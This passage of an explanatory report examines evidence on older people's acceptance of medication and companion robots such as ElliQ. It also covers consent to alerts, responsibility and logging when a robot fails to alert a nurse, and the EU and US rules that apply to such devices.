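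In a Swedish survey of 1,465 patients, 90% felt secure using automated dispensing and 93% said it helped them take the correct dose. Some 58% had used it for at least two years, much longer than most robot studies last. However, the questions were about medicine packed in sachets, and several of the other publications also concern sachets rather than a robot in the home. People who are content with sachets after years of use may still object to a machine that messages their nurse.

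The complaints were mostly practical. Patients struggled to open the sachets or read the small print on them, and a few thought the dispenser was too large. Two of the studies found that about a third of patients might not have been suitable for the system, some because they already had few problems with their medicines. These patients may be satisfied with a dispenser because it makes little difference to them.

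Mertz and colleagues found no research on how a dispenser had changed patients' daily lives, so they couldn't answer their review's question about losing visits from staff. This is a serious gap, because health services buy these machines partly to free staff for other patients. A nurse who brings a tablet may also notice a bruise or an empty fridge. If the robot replaces her visit, an alert about missed doses may become one of the few reasons anybody calls. A resident might then welcome an alert she would otherwise resent, or skip a tablet to get a visit.

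### Still using it months later

Two long-term users of ElliQ have appeared in the press. *This robot helps rural seniors stay healthier* (2026) describes Jan Worrell, one of the first participants in the Washington pilot in 2023, as still taking part at 85. In *Forget Gen Z*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) interviewed Anthony Niemiec, 88, who has had his ElliQ for about four years and sometimes tells it to leave him alone for a while. This is useful for designing reminders, since he has kept the robot partly because he can send it away, or at least has not found its interruptions bad enough to give it up.

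Two people's experience can show that long use is possible, but neither it nor the published percentages show how common it is. Fortune (2023) reports that 95% of ElliQ users in New York's programme said they felt less lonely. WAMC describes this as a 95% reduction in loneliness, a much stronger claim, because everyone in the 95% might feel only slightly less lonely. In Washington, 95% of pilot participants also reported less loneliness and 100% found the robot useful for their wellness, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ*. The company's announcement on PR Newswire attributes the pilot's figures to current participants, so the figures may exclude people who had returned the robot.

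Surveys of acceptance can have a selection effect, in which the people counted differ from the people one wants to know about. Suppose a programme offers a robot to 100 people. Forty accept, 25 still have it a year later, 20 of those answer a survey, and 19 of them say it is useful. The programme could truthfully report that 95% of respondents found the robot useful, even though only 19 of the 100 people offered one said so.

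Counts of daily use are hard to interpret because it is unclear what they include. Washington participants averaged 60 interactions with ElliQ a day but only 145 health-related activities a year. A medicine reminder every morning would produce 365 a year, so the count of health-related activities apparently excludes reminders. ElliQ also starts conversations itself, so a high number of interactions could include exchanges in which the user told it to be quiet.

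Novelty can distort short studies, because people often use a new device more in the first weeks than they will later. *Likable or Intelligent?* (2025) reports a study of a Pepper robot that ran for eight weeks to reduce this effect. The 23 older participants were recruited through a newspaper and were all already interested in managing their health with assistive technology, a bias that a longer study does not correct. Novelty can also make a robot less welcome at first. Niemiec said, "You feel like a dummy at first talking to this thing", but he got used to it.

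An early randomised trial of ElliQ should have provided better evidence, but its record shows no results. MedPath's *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness* (2019) lists 54 participants, some of whom got the robot immediately while the others waited eight weeks. The trial finished in July 2020. Participants had to return the robot after eight weeks, so the trial could not show whether they would have kept using it. Broadbent, who led the New Zealand robot trial and has studied ElliQ with its maker, later told The Robot Report that a randomised trial should be the next step for ElliQ.

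In October 2026, the University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB, 2026) was recruiting people aged 65 or over for a Texas-funded study of how they use ElliQ at home. The study's leader, Melissa Morrow, says that "if ElliQ doesn't fit into someone's life, that is a finding too", so the study should reveal reasons for giving up ElliQ that a survey of satisfied users would miss. But it lasts only about eight weeks. No independent study appears to have reported how many people still use ElliQ after a year, and Berlinger and colleagues write that long-term datasets on older adults' use of AI tools don't yet exist.

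### The New Hampshire households

*UNH’s Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* (Sanborn, 2025) describes home pilots of the University of New Hampshire's robots with five families, lasting about six months each. One participant initially wanted a daily reminder to put on suitable shoes before a walk, and he understood and agreed to it. After living with the reminder, he found it intrusive because he already knew he could manage without it. A governor should therefore let people withdraw consent to a reminder at any time without having to give up the robot.

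The same university supplied the Stretch robot that reminds Brian Marquis about meals and medicine. He told the Los Angeles Times that its prompts had almost "set me free", because he couldn't remember to wash properly without them. His wife Brenda, who uses a wheelchair and looks after him, can now leave him with the robot while she buys groceries or plays mahjong. Unlike the man with the shoes, he feels that the reminders make him more independent, perhaps because he believes he needs them.

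One household proves little, and this one is unusual. Brenda Marquis contacted the university to ask about robotic dogs after she and her husband, Brian, had lost their second service dog and struggled to find home care. Brian is younger than most people in these studies, and a research laboratory supports the robot. The couple's account is good evidence that such a robot can help two people who wanted one, but it doesn't show how Brian would feel if he refused a tablet and the robot told his wife.

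### From companion to monitor

In March 2026, Intuition Robotics announced that Washington's Medicaid programme, which pays for health care for people on low incomes, would cover ElliQ for eligible people who receive long-term care services. Fierce Healthcare reports no cap on the number of people covered. The decision makes the robot affordable for many more people, but a state's willingness to pay for it does not show that users want to keep it.

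The robot has also changed. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*, which Broadbent and the company's staff published in 2024, describes a consumer device that is not intended to detect medical conditions. By 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare, the company had added an app for caregivers, fall-risk assessments, and a "check-engine-light" alert that tells clinicians when a change in the user's condition calls for an assessment. People who welcomed ElliQ in 2023 because it told jokes had not agreed to these additions.

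The company's code of ethics, which Berlinger and colleagues analyse in their preprint, requires explicit and specific permission before the robot shares data. While developing ElliQ, the team discussed whether a caregiver who pays for the robot should have a claim on its data, and decided that the user should control the data. Under the code, a daughter who pays the subscription would hear about missed tablets only if her mother had agreed to share that information. Another principle is that the robot should not discuss medicines in front of guests. A medication robot could follow it by saying only that it has a private message.

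These are good rules for a governor, but Berlinger and colleagues studied the company's documents, not its users. Their study therefore can't show whether an 85-year-old who agreed to an alert understood who would receive it. They argue that health monitoring needs the user's consent and that a companion robot differs from a surveillance device. The new clinical alerts make that distinction harder to maintain, especially if the person enjoys the robot's company so much that they stop thinking about the monitoring.

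### How older people, relatives and nurses differ

In interviews for *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026), a family caregiver wanted a robot that would sit in the kitchen "and just remind them". Another participant said the robot should know whether the person "likes being told or asked". Carers often chose not to correct a disoriented person with dementia. They didn't want a robot to add to their work, and one participant hoped it might get someone back to bed at night without disturbing the carer.

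The table compares the three groups, and includes what Draper and Sorell's focus groups thought about falls and about records that patients can't falsify. The comparison is rough because the groups come from different countries and answered different questions.

| | Older people | Relatives | Nurses and other paid carers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders | Often welcome them, but may resent a prompt for something they can manage | Want them simple and unobtrusive, and value the time they save | Mostly positive about dispensers, though some kept checking on patients |
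| Monitoring | Worry about privacy, and some compare it to Big Brother | Some are uncomfortable with cameras in the home | Some like a record that the patient can't falsify |
| Alerts | Most accept a call for help after a fall | Want to know about danger, but not to be disturbed without need | Some consider fall alerts a minimum condition for living at home |

Older people in more than one country worry about monitoring. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of a companion robot with 17 people in London and eight outpatients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka. Both groups saw its potential as a companion but raised concerns about privacy, control of their data and the loss of human contact.

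Older people and their carers may differ most in which mistakes affect them. A reminder that annoys a resident doesn't disturb her daughter, but an unnecessary alert at three in the morning wakes the daughter. The daughter might therefore prefer more reminders and fewer alerts, and her mother the reverse. None of these studies included both a resident's and her carer's views on the same missed tablet.

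### Which findings concern a governor

Most of this evidence, such as loneliness scores, small print on sachets and the pleasure of a chat, would be the same whether or not the robot had a governor. The findings about prompts are more relevant. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites a study of 173 people who had used ElliQ for 30 days, in which 80% felt less lonely but some found its unprompted remarks surprising or annoying. Other studies in the paper found that people considered such remarks intrusive, patronising or a threat to their independence. A governor could reduce the annoyance by limiting when the robot speaks, although it might also remove some of the company that people valued.

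There is much less direct evidence about acceptance of a governor's choices. Shim and Arkin's nine interviewees judged a governor's interventions, but only in acted videos, and Draper and Sorell's participants discussed alerts in invented cases. It is easier to say that a robot should report the falls of Louis, a character in those cases, than to have a robot report your own.

To find out whether people accept that a robot may report on them, researchers would have to keep studying them after the first real alert. They could ask each resident beforehand which missed doses the robot may report and to whom, then interview her again after it reports one. They should also record how many people turn off the alerts, return the robot, or remove pills from the dispenser without taking them to avoid a report.

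## Records, responsibility and legal duties

Suppose the resident says "Not today" every morning for three weeks when the robot reminds her to take her blood-pressure tablet. The robot accepts each refusal but never alerts her nurse, although the resident had agreed to an alert after three missed days. She then has a stroke, and her daughter wants to know who is responsible.

Only a person or an organisation can be held responsible, since a robot can't pay damages or lose a professional licence. It's also possible that nobody is legally liable. People who take every tablet also have strokes, so the missed doses may not have caused this one. The resident had asked for an alert, so somebody needs to find out why it never came. If she had instead asked for no alerts, and had the capacity to make that decision, the robot's silence would have been what she wanted.

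### What each party controlled

| Party | What it controlled | How it could have stopped the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The sensors, software and updates | An update resets the count of missed days every night |
| Rule author | The conditions that trigger an alert | The rule counts ignored reminders but not refusals |
| Care provider | Local settings, contact details and staffing | A manager raises the threshold, or nobody reads the alerts |
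| Prescriber | The prescription and the medicine's risk rating | The doctor enters the tablet as low-risk, which turns alerts off |
| Family | Parts of the home set-up, such as the internet connection | Her son unplugs the router |

Several of these failures can combine. If the manufacturer ships the robot with a 30-day threshold and the provider never changes it to three days, either could have prevented the failure. The family usually has the least control, because a daughter who refills the dispenser may never see the alert settings.

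If one person wrote an if-then rule, its author is easy to identify. In the Andersons' method, ethicists judged the training cases and software derived the principle from those cases. In Ramanayake and Nallur's method, a practitioner's verdicts on other cases can decide what happens to the current resident. If a language model is used to decide whether to send alerts, there may be no rule and therefore no rule author, only a company that trained the model and another that chose to use it.

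### What the log must hold

An ordinary log records what a robot did, but here the fault is something it didn't do. The governor should therefore make an entry whenever it checks a rule, even if the rule doesn't fire. This is an invented entry for the third morning:

| Field | Entry | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptions | She said "Not today" at 8:15; compartment full; third missed day | Whether the robot understood her and counted correctly |
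| Options considered | Log the dose; alert the nurse | Whether the software considered an alert at all |
| Rule applied | Nurse alert; did not fire because 3 is below 30 | Why the robot stayed silent |
| Rule version | Version 7, in which the provider's manager raised the threshold from 3 to 30 | Who changed the rule, and when |
| Alert sent | None | Whether the fault came before or after sending |
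| Human response | None, as there was no alert | Whether anybody had a chance to act |

With this entry, an investigator can trace responsibility to the manager, and also to the manufacturer if its software let the manager override the resident's agreement without telling her. If the entry omitted the rule version, the investigator would see only that the robot followed its rule.

If the robot sends an alert, the log should show when it reached the nurse's phone, when she opened it and what she did. Otherwise, the provider could claim that the message never arrived, or the manufacturer could claim that the nurse ignored it.

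### The ethical black box

The roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that robots carry an equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which they called an ethical black box. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) calls the internal state of the robot's ethical governor crucial data for such a box, because it would let an investigator find out exactly why the robot made a wrong decision.

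*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a first draft of an open standard for these devices. The box records time-stamped data about the robot's sensors, movements and decisions. Data flows only from the robot to the box, so recording can't affect what the robot does. One proposed use is letting the robot answer "Why did you just do that?" The one-way flow complicates this because, as Winfield and colleagues acknowledge, the robot would have to read its own black box to answer.

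The draft is better suited to investigating a collision than three weeks of missed tablets. Its suggested recording rate is every two seconds for movements and short-range sensor readings and every ten seconds for camera images, which adds up to 51,840 records a day. Once the box is full, it overwrites the oldest records. With room for a million, it would start doing so after about 19 days, so it would have lost the resident's first refusals by the time of the stroke. A separate medication log would need only a few entries a day and could keep them for years.

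Most of the fields that matter here are also optional. Each box must record the name of a responsible person, but it doesn't have to identify the robot's operator, here the care provider. The field for a decision and its reason is optional, and the draft has no dedicated field for the options considered or the rule version, although a manufacturer could add them in a field reserved for its own data. The draft protects each record with a non-cryptographic checksum, which can reveal accidental damage but wouldn't stop someone from altering an entry and calculating a new checksum. A log that may become evidence needs stronger protection.

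IEEE 7001 is a transparency standard from the IEEE, an international engineering association. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), it sets measurable, testable levels of transparency for five groups of stakeholders: users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. An organisation can use the levels to assess an existing robot or to specify a new one.

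A resident might want to ask why the robot has gone quiet, or what it would do if she skipped tomorrow's tablet as well, while an investigator needs the log entries from three weeks ago. A robot could therefore score well for users and badly for investigators, so a buyer should ask for both scores.

### When a reminder becomes a medical device

In the EU, whether a product counts as a medical device depends mainly on what the manufacturer says it is for. The Medical Device Regulation covers equipment and software intended for medical purposes such as treating, preventing or monitoring disease. A timer that plays a tune at eight o'clock is probably not covered, but a system that tracks missed doses so that a nurse can decide whether to change the treatment is much more likely to be.

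Software that supplies information for treatment decisions is normally in class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. A governor that decides when to tell a nurse about missed insulin could be in a class above IIa, because a mistake could cause serious harm.

The United States has a specific category for connected dispensers, the remote medication management system. According to the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Total Product Life Cycle* database, such a system stores a patient's prescribed medicines in a delivery unit, lets a medical provider schedule them remotely, releases doses at the patient's command and records a history for the health professional. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) puts it in Class II, the middle of three risk classes, and requires it to meet special controls set out in FDA guidance. FindLaw's version, *Remote Medication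 Management System*, updated in January 2025, has the same classification.

In 2022 guidance, the FDA said it did not intend to enforce device requirements for software that only prompts people to keep to a set medication schedule. An ethical governor that weighs a person's refusal of a dose and decides whether to call a nurse does more than prompt, so this policy may not cover it.

### The EU AI Act after the 2026 amendments

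The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These duties include managing risks, keeping technical documentation, recording events automatically and allowing human oversight. Providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, which is long enough to cover the resident's three weeks of refusals if her daughter complains promptly.

These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The main dates for a care robot are now:

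| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the old Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for uses listed in the AI Act, including emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply, even if they were on the market earlier |

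A medication robot would most likely become high-risk as a medical device. This happens if its AI is itself a device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent assessment. Under the amended Act, software used only for convenience or non-safety assistance isn't a safety component, but software whose failure would endanger health is. A governor that reports missed insulin might therefore be a safety component, while one that schedules vitamin reminders might not.

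A robot that infers frustration from a resident's face or voice, perhaps to decide how to word a reminder, might also fall under the listed uses as an emotion recognition system and face the earlier deadline.

Some governors may not legally count as AI systems. The Act's introductory text excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, which could include a governor running the three rules for the blood-pressure tablet. But the amended Act lists "symbolic AI and expert systems" among the technologies that assessors may handle, so using explicit rules doesn't guarantee an exemption. A governor whose principle was learned from cases, as in GenEth, is more likely to qualify as AI. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the European Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification were still in draft in July.

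A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk dispenser before the duties start can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A family could therefore buy a new dispenser in 2029 that doesn't have to meet the Act's logging rules. A robot intended for a public home-care service must comply by August 2030, even if the same model was on sale before the duties started.

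### Machinery law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) applies to powered assemblies with at least one moving part, including most mobile care robots. It excludes many household appliances, so it is less clear whether it covers a small motorised dispenser. It also excludes research machines built for temporary use in laboratories. This exclusion covers many prototypes in this field, but may not cover a robot on trial in somebody's home. The consultancy IBF Solutions notes that the old directive ends on 20 January 2027, when the new rules begin to apply.

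Two of its requirements concern records. A machine must keep a log of interventions and of new versions of its safety software for five years after each upload. A machine that can change its own behaviour and works with some autonomy must also keep data on its software's safety-related decisions for one year.

These records would help less with the missed alert than they seem to. Manufacturers must keep them only to show a national authority that the machine complies, so the regulation gives the daughter no right to see them. Telling a nurse about a refused tablet is also unlikely to count as a safety function, since machinery law deals mainly with dangers the machine creates, such as an arm that hits someone.

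Under the EU machinery rules, a lost connection or power cut must not create a hazardous situation, and operators must not be able to change settings if the change could create one. Where relevant, a self-adapting machine must also explain to its operators what it is going to do and why. The 2026 amendments took machinery out of the main part of the AI Act, so the Commission must add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

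### Health data

A record that somebody refused a blood-pressure tablet is health data, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects more strictly than ordinary personal data. A company or care provider needs a specific legal ground to use such data, such as the resident's explicit consent or the need to provide care under a professional duty of confidentiality. If the resident is unconscious, protecting her life is also a legal ground. The EU left these protections largely unchanged when it amended the AI Act.

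The legal ground for alerting a resident's nurse doesn't automatically cover alerting her son. Where the provider relies on consent, withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it, so a resident who agreed by speaking to the robot shouldn't have to write a letter to stop the alerts. She also has a right to a copy of her data, including the log entries about her.

The GDPR also limits the log, because organisations may collect only the data they need and keep it only as long as they need it. The draft black box can store sound clips and camera images, and a picture every ten seconds would record much of her life that has nothing to do with her medicine. The medication log could instead hold what the software concluded and, if she has agreed, a short recording of her saying "Not today". Without the recording, an investigator couldn't tell whether the robot had misheard her.

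In the United States, the main federal health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to health providers, insurers and the companies that handle records for them. HIPAA may not cover a manufacturer that sells a reminder robot directly to a family, though consumer protection law and state privacy laws can still apply.

### What the technical standards ask for

None of the main standards for care robots appears to require an ethical governor.

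ISO 13482 deals with the physical safety of service robots, including contact between robots and people. ISO plans to replace the 2014 edition with a second one, which was still a final draft in mid-2026. ISO does not intend the new edition for medical applications, so it may not suit a robot sold as a medical device. Because the standard deals with physical safety, a robot could also meet it and still tell a resident's whole family about her medication.

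The British guide BS 8611, published in 2016 with a new edition in 2023, recommends that designers look for ethical hazards, such as deception or loss of privacy, and reduce them as they would physical ones. *RoboTed* (2020), a case study of this kind of ethical risk assessment, cites the guide. For a medication robot, designers might identify unwanted disclosure as a hazard and a governor as one way to reduce it. But the guide only makes recommendations, and a simple privacy setting might reduce the risk enough without a governor.

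IEC 63310, published in 2025, sets performance criteria for robots that support older people in connected homes. The criteria cover how well a robot carries out its functions, but a robot can quickly and reliably send an alert to the wrong person.

### Whether a governor shifts the blame

A care provider could tell the daughter that the robot followed its ethical rules. That sounds better than saying that a manager raised the alert threshold to 30 days, although both describe the same event. The objection to governors is that they make this evasion easier, because calling a setting "ethical" can make a staffing decision look like a moral conclusion that a machine reached by itself.

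The usual defence of explicit rules is that they make human choices easier to inspect. A nurse who quietly stops following up missed tablets may leave no record of her decision. A 30-day threshold is written down, applies to every resident with that setting, and can be challenged before anyone is harmed. If a language model doesn't send an alert, an inspector has much less to examine.

This reply is convincing only if the rule's history is available too. The log shows that the manager changed three days to 30, but not why. The manager may have wanted to save money, or nurses may have had so many false alerts that they had begun to ignore real ones. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) distinguishes the transparency of a machine from the transparency of the decisions behind it, and argues that investigators may need both. Each new version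 of the rule should therefore include the reason for the change, the approver's name, and the results of the checks made before use.

Explicit rules can also make it easier to blame the people with the least power. The provider might blame the nurse who clicked "accept" on a list of 40 default settings, or the resident who signed the agreement. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The nurse's acceptance should count for little if the nurse couldn't change the settings or didn't have time to read them.

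The daughter also needs a way to get the records. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a new product liability directive that treats software as a product and lets courts order manufacturers to disclose relevant evidence. If a manufacturer doesn't comply, the court can presume that the product was defective. The directive applies only to products that go on sale after that date, and it wouldn't by itself make the care provider liable for a manager's decision. To hold the provider liable, the daughter would have to rely on national negligence law or on the provider's contract with her mother.
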